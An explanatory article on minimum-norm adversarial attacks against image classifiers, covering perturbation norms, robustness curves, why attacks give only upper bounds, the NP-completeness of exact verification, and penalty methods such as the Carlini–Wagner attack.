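# Minimum-norm adversarial attacks: adaptive norm constraints and the cost of measuring robustness

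## What a minimum-norm attack measures

A minimum-norm adversarial attack searches for the smallest change to a single input that makes a trained classifier mislabel it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Most of the work concerns images, where the change can be too slight for a person to see. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann et al., 2018) shows a photograph of a curly-coated retriever beside an altered copy that a neural network labels as a microwave.

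The size of the smallest change that makes a classifier err on an input is the distance from that input to the nearest mistake. Collecting these distances over, say, a thousand test inputs shows how well the classifier withstands deliberate interference. Practical attacks find small changes but are not sure to find the smallest, and finding smaller ones usually takes more computation.

### The classifier and its decision boundary

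An input x is a list of d numbers. For a 28 × 28 grey-scale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, d is 784, and each number is the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier turns x into one raw score per class, f_1(x) to f_C(x). These scores are called logits, and the classifier picks the class with the highest one.

An attack needs to know how close the classifier is to changing its answer. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, use the margin loss for this, which is the score of the true class y minus the best score among the other classes:

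L(x, y) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), where j runs over every class except y.

Suppose an image shows a 3, the score for "3" is 4.1, the score for "8" is 3.2, and all other scores are lower. Then L is 0.9 and the classifier is correct. If a change to the image moves those two scores to 3.5 and 3.6, L drops to −0.1 and the classifier labels the image "8". The decision boundary is the set of points where L is 0, meaning the true class ties with the highest-scoring other class.

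To lower L, an attack uses the gradient with respect to the input, a vector of d numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which L changes as that pixel gets brighter. A small step against the gradient lowers L more than a step of the same ℓ2 length in any other direction, but only near the current point, because the rates change as x moves.

Computing the gradient requires white-box access. Rony and colleagues define this as perfect knowledge of the system, including the network's architecture and learned weights, and treat it as the worst case for the defender. With this access, an attack can run the model forwards to get the scores and backwards to get the gradient, as often as its budget allows. The true smallest distance depends only on the classifier and the input, so access affects only how closely an attack can approach it.

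### Four ways to size a perturbation

The change added to x is called the perturbation, written δ, and a norm turns it into a single number. The four norms in common use give the following values for the four-pixel perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0).

- ℓ0 counts the pixels that change at all: 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
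- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one pixel: 0.4.

(Strictly, ℓ0 is no norm, since doubling δ leaves it unchanged. The field calls it one anyway.)

The choice matters because it decides which of two perturbations counts as smaller. Here are two that an attack might make to an MNIST image:

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changes by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
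| All 784 pixels change by 0.01 | 784 | 7.84 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The single-pixel change is smaller than the change spread over the whole image under ℓ0 and ℓ1, but larger under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Attacks that minimise ℓ0 therefore tend to change a few pixels by a lot, while attacks that minimise ℓ∞ tend to change many pixels slightly.

Robustness under one norm need not carry over to another. Pintor and colleagues attacked two MNIST networks, one undefended and one trained on ℓ∞ attacks. The smallest median ℓ∞ distance that any of their attacks found was 0.134 for the undefended network and 0.330 for the trained one. But the undefended network had the larger distance in ℓ1 (5.57 against 2.95) and, by a smaller margin, in ℓ2 (1.41 against 1.23). Because these are two separate networks, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training, but it does show that a claim about a model's robustness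 is incomplete without a specified norm.

### The problem in full

Given an input x with true class y, a minimum-norm attack tries to solve this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over all δ, subject to L(x + δ, y) < 0 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

The subscript p stands for whichever of the four norms the evaluator chose. The condition on L requires the model to misclassify the perturbed input. The last condition, the box constraint, keeps every pixel in its valid range, so a pixel at 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05. Without it, an attack could return a short distance to a point that is not a valid image.

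If the classifier already gets x wrong, the solution is δ = 0. Otherwise, the best solution is at the decision boundary. Because the condition on L is a strict inequality, an attack must end slightly past the boundary, but it can get arbitrarily close, so the gap makes no practical difference.

This is the untargeted form, in which any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack fixes the wrong answer t in advance and requires the score of t to exceed all the others, so its condition becomes

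max f_j(x + δ) − f_t(x + δ) < 0, where j runs over every class except t.

Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest of the targeted solutions over all wrong classes. It can be much smaller than the perturbation needed to reach a particular class. On the undefended MNIST network, the ℓ2 attack of Pintor and colleagues found a median perturbation norm of 1.41 when any error counted and 2.28 when it had to reach a given class.

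An untargeted measurement can also use targeted runs. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) aim some of their runs at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, but accept any misclassification found along the way. The target only guides the search to parts of the input space that it might otherwise miss.

A fixed-radius attack poses a different problem. The evaluator picks a radius ε beforehand, and the attack looks for the worst error within it:

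minimise L(x + δ, y) over all δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

Minimum-norm and fixed-radius attacks use the same two quantities, with objective and constraint exchanged. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) derives both from one problem with two competing goals, a low margin loss L and a small perturbation. Lowering L generally takes a larger perturbation, and shrinking the perturbation brings L back up towards 0. After crossing the decision boundary, a fixed-radius attack uses the remaining radius to make the error more confident, while a minimum-norm attack turns back towards the original input x to look for a nearer crossing.

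### From distances to a robustness curve

Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under every perturbation of size ε or less. If the smallest distance to a misclassification is known for each input, robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose distance is greater than ε.

Suppose five inputs have distances 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The first distance is 0 because the classifier gets that input wrong without any perturbation. The median distance is 0.3. At radius 0.35, only the inputs at 0.4 and 0.7 are still classified correctly under attack, so robust accuracy is 40%.

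The same five distances also give robust accuracy at every other radius. Plotting robust accuracy against the radius produces a descending staircase called the robustness curve. It starts at 80% at radius 0, which is the accuracy on unaltered inputs, then drops to 60% at 0.1, 40% at 0.3, 20% at 0.4 and 0% at 0.7. With a thousand inputs, the steps are so small that the curve looks smooth. The area under the curve always equals the mean distance, which here is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.30. The median is also 0.3 in this example, but only by coincidence.

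Even a perfect fixed-radius attack at 0.35 would succeed on only the first three of the five inputs, giving the correct robust accuracy of 40%. The result would not show whether the smallest successful perturbation of the fourth input has norm 0.36 or 3. For other radii, it would show only that robust accuracy is at least 40% at smaller radii and at most 40% at larger ones.

Getting a full curve from such an attack requires running it many times. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a binary search on ε, repeated for each input, to find the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds. AutoAttack, a widely used sequence of four attacks, reports accuracy at one radius, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii per model and joined the points with straight lines. A minimum-norm attack needs one run per input, and the evaluator can choose the radius afterwards. Only experiments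 can show whether its figure at a given radius is as good as that of an attack aimed at exactly that radius.

Many comparisons still use a single radius. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, Scionis and colleagues list the customary radii as 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ radius lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the corresponding radii are 40, 3.0 and 4/255. Two models' curves may cross, so the model that is better at the customary radius can be worse at another.

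Minimum-norm results are also often reported as a single number, usually the median distance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting distortion, meaning perturbation size, instead of success rate when an attack has no preset limit. Such an attack can change the image by any amount, so it will nearly always succeed, and a success rate near 100% doesn't show how much change it needed. When Pintor and colleagues compute the median, they enter 0 for an input that the classifier already gets wrong and infinity for one on which the attack finds no adversarial example. The median can stay finite when some distances are infinite, but the mean cannot. If the attack had failed on the fifth input above, the median would still be 0.3. The median would become infinite only if the attack failed on at least three of the five inputs.

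A median also doesn't describe the tail of the distribution. If the last two distances were 0.31 and 0.32 instead of 0.4 and 0.7, the median would be the same, but robust accuracy at 0.35 would fall from 40% to zero.

### Why every attack gives an upper bound

If an attack returns a misclassified point at distance 0.5 from x, the smallest distance to a misclassified point is at most 0.5. Anyone can check this by running the classifier on that point and measuring the perturbation. The attack may have missed a nearer error, so the distance it returns is only an upper bound on the smallest distance. A failed search is recorded as infinity and gives no finite upper bound.

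If every measured distance is at least the true distance, then the measured share of inputs that survive at any radius is at least the true share, so the measured curve is an upper bound on the true curve. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defended models, makes the same point about robust accuracies measured with attacks.

The error always makes the model look more robust than it is. If a weaker attack on the same five inputs returns 0, 0.15, 0.5 and 0.4 for the first four and fails on the fifth, the median becomes 0.4 and robust accuracy at radius 0.35 becomes 60%. The model hasn't changed, so all of the apparent improvement comes from the attack's poorer search, but a reader who sees only the 60% cannot tell.

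Real bounds can be far looser than that. Pintor and colleagues ran three attacks under ℓ1 on one defended MNIST network, tuning the settings separately for each image. The median distances were 109.4, 5.44 and 1.96. All three are valid upper bounds on the true median, but the first is more than fifty times the last. An evaluator who ran only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness to ℓ1 perturbations. The true median may be lower still than 1.96.

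More often the revisions are small. The original claim for one defended CIFAR-10 network was 67.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The best evaluation before Pintor and colleagues lowered this to 66.4%, and their own attack lowered it to 65.5%. But their figure comes from 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The final 0.9-point drop is therefore not firm evidence of a stronger attack unless both attacks were tested on the same images.

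An attack can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example but never underestimate it, so results from different attacks are easy to combine by taking the smallest distance found for each input. Adding an attack can only tighten the estimate or leave it unchanged. Lower bounds, which certify that no adversarial example exists within some distance, require a different kind of method.

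### Where the formulation came from

The usual starting point for deep networks is *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the network's classification while keeping the image in its valid range. According to Rony and colleagues, the paper replaces this problem with an easier approximation, a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a classification term.

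In the same year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (the openly available copy dates from 2017). Later authors often cite the two papers together, but Biggio and colleagues posed the fixed-radius problem. They argued that a serious attacker would want a confident misclassification within some maximum distance, because a defender can stop an attack that only just crosses the decision boundary by shifting the decision threshold a little. They credit the setting where crossing the boundary is enough to work published between 2004 and 2012 on simpler classifiers, such as linear ones. The idea of finding the smallest change that evades a classifier is therefore older than the interest in deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, likewise describes research on attacks against machine learning as well established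 before 2014, and mentions a workshop on the subject as early as 2007.

Biggio and colleagues' main experiment tested classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking the file, so the attack could only raise counts, and the ℓ1 distance was the number of keywords added. They plotted the share of malicious files that evaded detection against the number of permitted additions, from 0 to 50. A robustness curve would instead show the share still detected. A linear classifier almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions.

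Neural networks seemed much harder to evade in the same test. The paper attributed this to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. Evasion became markedly easier when the attack included a term that drew the search towards known legitimate files, an early example of a weak attack making a model look more robust than it was.

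### What a norm says about visibility and real threats

In the PDF case the norm measured the attacker's effort. For images it usually stands in for how visible the perturbation is, which it measures only roughly. Rony and colleagues note that ℓ2 is common in computer vision, for instance in judging image compression, but that it does not perfectly capture how similar two images look. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which built attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, takes no position on which is best and says that none matches human perception perfectly.

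A change can have a large norm without altering the image in any way that matters to a person. Raising 600 black background pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 each, to a very dark grey, gives a change with an ℓ2 size of √600 × 0.1, or about 2.4. This is well above the median of 1.41 that sufficed to fool the undefended network, but nobody would misread the digit. Conversely, a change to one pixel has an ℓ0 size of 1 and may be plainly visible as a speck.

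The norm also does not describe what an attacker can do. Someone trying to get past a spam filter can rewrite words as long as the message still makes sense. Someone holding an object up to a camera controls the angle and lighting, and has no reason to keep the sum of squared pixel changes small. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks evaluators to justify any ℓp bound they place on the adversary, and to model a realistic adversary when a defence claims to provide security.

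Biggio and colleagues objected that few real attackers would stop at the nearest error when a more confident one is within reach, and the objection applies here too. The minimum distance is better understood as a measurement of the classifier, much as a breaking load is a measurement of a beam. It is the size, under a stated norm, of the smallest perturbation that can cause an error. *RobustBench* lists uses of ℓp robustness that involve no attacker, including transfer learning and making a model's behaviour easier to interpret.

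## Why the smallest perturbation is hard to find

A single division gives the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's prediction. For a deep network, the same division gives only an estimate, and finding the exact size can take hours even when the network is small.

### The linear case

Suppose a classifier has two classes and its scores are linear in the pixel values. The margin loss L is then linear too. Its gradient g is the same at every point, and a perturbation δ changes L by exactly g·δ, the sum of each pixel's change times that pixel's gradient:

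L(x + δ) = L(x) + g·δ.

Reaching the decision boundary requires g·δ = −L(x). Hölder's inequality limits how large g·δ can be for a perturbation of a given size:

|g·δ| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with index q is called the dual norm. ℓ2 is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other (1/∞ counts as 0). Any δ that reaches the boundary therefore satisfies

‖δ‖ₚ ≥ L(x) / ‖g‖_q.

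Under each of these three norms some perturbation attains this value exactly, so the right-hand side is the distance. Take an image of two pixels with L(x) = 0.5 and g = (0.6, 0.8):

| Norm of δ | Dual norm of g | Distance | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 | 0.5 | (−0.3, −0.4) |
| ℓ∞ | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | 0.357 | (−0.357, −0.357) |
| ℓ1 | max(0.6, 0.8) = 0.8 | 0.625 | (0, −0.625) |

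All three perturbations lower L by 0.5. Under ℓ2, the smallest such perturbation points opposite the gradient. Under ℓ∞, only the largest change to a pixel counts, so the smallest perturbation changes both pixels by the same amount. Under ℓ1, it changes only the second pixel, where each unit of change lowers L by 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the first.

ℓ0 has no dual norm, but the linear problem is still easy. The most that a pixel can lower L is its gradient, in absolute value, times the room it has to move in the helpful direction. Adding up these amounts from the largest downwards until they exceed L(x) gives the smallest number of pixels.

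With more than two classes, L is the smallest of the linear gaps, one for each wrong class. The evaluator computes the distance for each gap and keeps the smallest distance. For ten classes, this takes nine divisions.

### What changes in a deep network

In a deep network the gradient varies from point to point, so L(x)/‖g‖_q only estimates the distance. Some attacks use this estimate to set their radius while they run.

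A single bend in the function is enough to mislead a search. Most of the networks in this section are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Suppose one pixel has the value 0.4 and changing it by δ gives

L = 0.5 − δ − 5 max(0, −δ − 0.1).

At δ = 0 the slope is −1, so an attack that follows the gradient brightens the pixel and reaches the boundary at δ = 0.5. Darkening the pixel first raises L to 0.6 at δ = −0.1, but L then falls steeply and reaches 0 at δ = −0.25. The true distance to the boundary is therefore 0.25, half of both the distance the attack found and the linear estimate.

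Small adjustments around δ = 0.5 would not reveal the better answer, so this point is a local minimum. The local minimum exists because the misclassified region is not convex. The region has two separate pieces, and the straight line between them passes through correctly classified points. In a convex region, any locally nearest point would also be the nearest overall. For deep networks, Pintor and colleagues note that the loss is typically non-convex and the problem may have several locally optimal solutions.

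A fixed-radius attack has constraints that are easy to enforce. If a step leaves the ℓ2 ball of radius ε around x, the attack scales the perturbation back to length ε. For ℓ∞ it limits each pixel's change to ε, and for ℓ0 it keeps only the largest changes. These operations are projections, which replace a point with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. Rony and colleagues point out that a minimum-norm attack instead constrains the model's prediction, and that no simple projection handles this constraint. Projecting x onto the misclassified region would mean finding the nearest misclassified point, which is the original problem.

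It also becomes harder to balance a small perturbation against a low loss. In the linear example, each unit of ℓ2 length lowers L by at most 1 at every point in the search. In a deep network, this rate varies with the input and along the path. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of perturbation size and loss, and Rony and colleagues plotted the best weight found for each MNIST image. The weights ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so no single weight would have suited all the images.

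Three of the four norms add further difficulty because they are not smooth. ℓ0 stays constant under small changes to nonzero entries and jumps when an entry becomes zero, so its gradient is no use for reducing it. ℓ1 has a kink wherever a pixel's change is zero, and most changes are zero in a good ℓ1 solution. ℓ∞ depends only on the largest change. For δ = (0.30, 0.29, 0.10), a small gradient step to reduce the ℓ∞ norm changes only the first entry, and the second entry starts to matter once the first has fallen to 0.29.

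Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) ran into this last problem when they applied a general-purpose solver to fixed-radius attacks in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*. They replaced the ℓ∞ constraint with separate limits on every pixel, then combined these into one constraint to keep the number manageable. In their CIFAR-10 example, only the version with both changes finished within 600 seconds.

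The valid pixel range can rule out the best direction. Suppose the second pixel in the linear example has the value 0.2, so that it can fall by at most 0.2, while the first can fall much further. Cutting the ℓ2 solution (−0.3, −0.4) back to (−0.3, −0.2) lowers L by only 0.34, and the classifier is still correct. The first pixel must instead fall by 0.567, which raises the distances to 0.601 in ℓ2, 0.567 in ℓ∞ and 0.767 in ℓ1. For a linear classifier, standard optimisation software can still solve the problem exactly with these range limits. In a deep network, the limits add to all the other difficulties, and an image may have hundreds of thousands of pixels at or near a limit.

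Finally, the loss may be almost flat where the search begins. Many attacks raise the cross-entropy, the usual training loss, instead of lowering L directly. With two classes the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻ᴸ), and the size of its gradient is 1/(1 + eᴸ) times that of L. This factor is 0.5 at the boundary but about 0.000045 at L = 10, so for the same slope in L, the gradient at a confidently classified image is about 11,000 times weaker than at the boundary. Rony and colleagues report that the cross-entropy often increases by several orders of magnitude during a search, which makes it hard to choose a step size. Using L itself reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because a region where the relevant ReLUs all output zero is flat under any loss. A model has gradient masking when its gradients are useless to an attack but it is not robust.

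### What is NP-complete

If we fix which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (outputting zero), the network becomes linear. Finding the nearest error consistent with that pattern is then easy under ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) addresses whether a general method could avoid this explosion. It proves that deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs is an NP-complete problem. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the answer would lead to one for every other problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

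The proof turns logic into arithmetic. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each an "or" of three terms. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not a" is 1 − a, and "a or b or c" is

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)),

which is 0 when all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the values of its n clauses. Its output can reach n only if some assignment satisfies every clause, so anyone who could answer the question about the network could answer the question about the formula.

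This construction needs inputs of 0 or 1, but a network also accepts any number in between. Katz and colleagues added more ReLUs to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, but their condition also allows an input of 0.5. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired this step and filled a gap in the argument that solutions are quick to check, which requires a solution short enough to write down. The problem remains hard for a network with one hidden layer and a single output, so depth does not cause the difficulty. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the number of on-off patterns is then also bounded.

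Katz and colleagues allowed any linear constraints, but the problem is still hard in the special case of robustness. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within ℓ∞ distance ε of a given input, and extends the result to other ℓp norms. Finding the minimum distance is at least as hard, because comparing it with ε answers the yes-or-no question. Conversely, repeating the yes-or-no test in a binary search gives the minimum distance to any chosen precision.

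Approximating the minimum distance is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the minimum ℓ1 distance within a factor better than roughly ln n, where n is the number of neurons. The result describes how the guarantee must worsen as networks grow, but it does not give the error for any particular network.

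These are all worst-case results. They show that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method works for every ReLU network and every input. The networks in the proofs encode logical formulas. Marro and Lombardi say that they chose those networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice, and that average-case results are very difficult to obtain. The theorems therefore don't establish whether a trained image classifier is hard to analyse at a typical photograph, or how far an ordinary attack's answer lies from the true minimum. Measuring that distance requires solving some cases exactly.

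### What exact solvers found

Katz and colleagues built a solver, also called Reluplex, that postpones deciding whether each ReLU is on or off. It lets ReLUs temporarily hold inconsistent values, corrects them one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when the corrections keep failing. They tested it on networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs.

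For one test point, Reluplex found an adversarial input within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 in 24 seconds and took 609 seconds to prove that none exists within 0.025, so the exact distance is between 0.025 and 0.05. For another point, it proved that no adversarial input exists within any of five radii, taking 6 seconds for radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for radius 0.1. Larger radii take longer because more of the ReLUs can switch on or off within them.

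In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to check the Carlini–Wagner attack against true minimum distances. Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons and classified 97% of digits correctly. They also tested a copy that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on attacked images. They ran the attack on ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes. Starting from each result, they used binary search to find the minimum distance to within 0.001.

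Even at this size, many of the runs timed out. Under ℓ∞, Reluplex finished 38 of 90 runs on the ordinary network and 81 of 90 on the adversarially trained one. Under ℓ1, where the encoding needs an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, it finished 6 runs on the ordinary network and 64 on the adversarially trained one.

In the completed ℓ∞ runs, the average gap between the attack and the true minimum was 11.6% on both networks. In the completed ℓ1 runs, it was 6.3% on the adversarially trained network, but only six runs finished on the ordinary network, which is too few for a reliable figure. These averages cover only the cases that Reluplex could solve in time, and the gaps may be larger or smaller in the unsolved ones.

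In many instances the attack's error was much larger than the average. The true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result, so the attack overestimated the distance by 43% to 67%. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to local minima. The gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example, much as in the one-pixel example above. Gradient descent found the true solution when they moved the starting point slightly towards it. Random starting steps did not help significantly, so restarting an attack from random points may not fix this failure.

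Exact distances also let researchers evaluate a defence without relying on the strength of any attack. On the 35 ℓ∞ cases that Reluplex solved for both networks, adversarial training raised the mean minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, although the distance fell in seven of them.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made exact analysis much faster. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each ReLU whose state is uncertain gets a variable a that is 0 for off and 1 for on. If its input z must lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, these constraints make its output y equal to max(0, z):

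y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a = 0, the constraints force y to be 0, and when a = 1, they force y to equal z. The time savings come mainly from calculating the bounds l and u first. If u is negative, the ReLU is off for every perturbation within the radius, and if l is positive, it is always on. In both cases the ReLU needs no binary variable.

Most of their experiments determined robust accuracy at a fixed ℓ∞ radius, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image to solve the main program. They compared the results with projected gradient descent, a standard fixed-radius attack. The last column gives a range where the solver ran out of time on some images.

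| Network and radius | ReLUs | Uncertain ReLUs per image | Mean time per image | Robust accuracy by attack | Robust accuracy by solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, trained for provable robustness, 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, same design, trained for radius 0.4, 0.4 | 4,804 | 173 | 5.1 s | 60.8% | 51.0% |
| MNIST, same design, adversarially trained, 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 95.9% | 92.8–95.8% |
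| MNIST, one hidden layer, trained for provable robustness, 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 88.5% | 69.2–85.6% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, trained for provable robustness, 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 23.5% | 22.4–22.7% |

A network's total size does not reliably predict solving time. The network with 500 ReLUs took twenty times as long per image as the one with 107,496. Tjeng and colleagues found that time depended more on how many ReLUs remained uncertain and how many wrong classes the solver could rule out beforehand. The larger network, trained on CIFAR-10, classified just 27% of unaltered images correctly, so its short solving time does not show that the solver could handle accurate networks of that size.

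The attack's error was 0.3 percentage points on the first network in the table and nearly ten on the second. Tjeng and colleagues found that the attack nearly always succeeded when the minimum distance to an adversarial example was small, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached the radius of the permitted region. They explain that the attack succeeds only if it starts at a point from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example, and there are fewer such points when all the adversarial examples lie near the edge of the region.

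They also computed exact minimum distances on MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 units, and used them to check faster methods that prove a lower bound on the distance. Under ℓ∞, the best of those bounds was less than half the true minimum. Combining such a bound with an attack's upper bound would leave a wide interval. If the attack was as accurate as in the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, most of that interval would lie below the true distance.

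Combining several attacks appears to reduce the overestimate. Marro and Lombardi compared the distances found by a pool of seven attacks with exact distances on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The pool's average overestimate ranged from 2.04% to 4.65%, and its distances predicted the exact ones almost perfectly (average R² above 0.99). The 11.6% overestimate for one attack was measured on different networks with different settings, so this is not a controlled comparison.

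The sizes and solving times from 2017 are a poor guide to what exact solvers can do in 2026. The measured gaps cover only networks and inputs on which a solver could finish. Where no solver finishes, an evaluator doesn't know the true minimum and can only compare attacks with each other.

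## Penalty, boundary and bisection methods and what they cost

No simple projection finds the nearest misclassified point, so practical attacks solve an easier problem instead, often many times for each image. The computation this takes is usually measured in passes through the model, either forward for the scores or backward for one gradient. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, count the two separately. They prefer pass counts to running times because pass counts don't depend on the hardware or the quality of the code, and because the passes usually take far more computation than the rest of an attack. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, the attacks used between 100 and about 78,000 forward passes per image.

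### Penalty methods

A penalty method drops the strict requirement that the model must err and charges for correct classification instead, with a weight c:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · loss(x + δ) over all δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

With c fixed, gradient descent can minimise this sum. A step of size η changes the perturbation from δ to

δ − η(2δ + c∇loss(x + δ)).

The 2δ term shrinks the perturbation, and the gradient of the loss moves it towards the decision boundary. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. When the run ends, the attack picks another c and starts again. After the last run, it returns the smallest perturbation that caused an error.

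The 2013 attack of Szegedy and colleagues has this form, with cross-entropy as the loss and the weight on the size term rather than on the loss. It is called L-BFGS after its optimiser, and it uses a version that keeps the pixels in their valid range. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) calls the attack impractical for large models because the optimiser needs a lot of computation and every new weight requires another full run.

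*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, which keeps this outline but changes the loss and the handling of the pixel range. In its untargeted ℓ2 form the loss is max(L, 0), so the charge disappears as soon as the model errs, and only the size term remains. The attack also replaces δ with a new variable w, which has one entry per pixel:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

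Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image, and the optimiser can move freely without any clipping.

Real images store each pixel as one of 256 brightness levels. Rounding a minimum-norm adversarial example to these levels can undo the misclassification, because the example lies barely past the boundary. Carlini and Wagner repaired such cases by changing one pixel at a time by a single level until the attack worked again, and they report that this never failed.

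The ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, because the ℓ0 distance has no useful gradient. After each run, it freezes some pixels that have little effect on the classifier's output, then attacks again using only the remaining pixels. The final set of pixels is minimal in that the procedure cannot drop another, but a different, smaller set may exist.

The elastic-net attack (EAD) adapts the method to ℓ1 by adding a multiple of ‖δ‖₁ to the objective. To handle the kink at zero, each step first follows the gradient of the smooth terms, then shrinks every pixel's change by a fixed amount, setting any change smaller than that to zero. Matyasko and Chau count one forward and one backward pass per step, but in the runs Rony and colleagues measured in 2020, EAD made about two forward passes for every backward pass.

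### Why each input needs its own weight

The linear case shows how large c must be. Suppose the margin loss starts at m and falls by g for each unit of ℓ2 length, so that a perturbation of length s against the gradient gives L = m − gs. Until the perturbation reaches the boundary, the penalised objective is

s² + c(m − gs).

Its derivative, 2s − cg, is zero at s = cg/2. The boundary is at s = m/g. The minimum therefore reaches the boundary only if cg/2 ≥ m/g, which means

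c ≥ 2m/g².

With m = 0.5 and g = 1, the smallest sufficient weight is 1. At c = 0.9, the search settles at length 0.45, short of the boundary at 0.5, and extra steps do not help. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by 10 leaves every image's label and the boundary unchanged, but it raises m to 5 and g to 10, so the smallest sufficient weight falls to 0.1.

Setting c very high would guarantee success in this example, but it can make the perturbation longer than necessary. If the loss is L itself, without the cut-off at zero, the length cg/2 keeps growing with c. At c = 4 it is 2, four times the true distance. The cut-off in the Carlini–Wagner loss removes this overshoot in the linear case. In a deep network, however, a large c means that the first steps depend almost entirely on the loss and very little on the size term. The search then crosses the boundary wherever the loss falls fastest,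 which may be far from the nearest crossing.

The right weight differs from image to image because m and g do. Doubling the margin m doubles the threshold, and halving the slope g quadruples it. If the linear formula held exactly, a 64-fold range of slopes and a 16-fold range of margins would be enough to produce the spread of weights from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ that Rony and colleagues found on MNIST in 2018. They also found that adversarially trained models often need higher weights.

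The slope can also change during a single run. Carlini and Wagner tested several losses, including one based on the predicted probability of the target class, which is almost flat near a confidently classified image. When they let the weight c vary from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, it averaged 10⁶ for this loss. A weight that large moves the search away from the starting point, but the slope then rises steeply, and the same weight makes the loss term far larger than the size term.

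Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that produces an adversarial example is often the best choice. On MNIST, its result was within 5% of the result from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. They look for it by binary search, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure.

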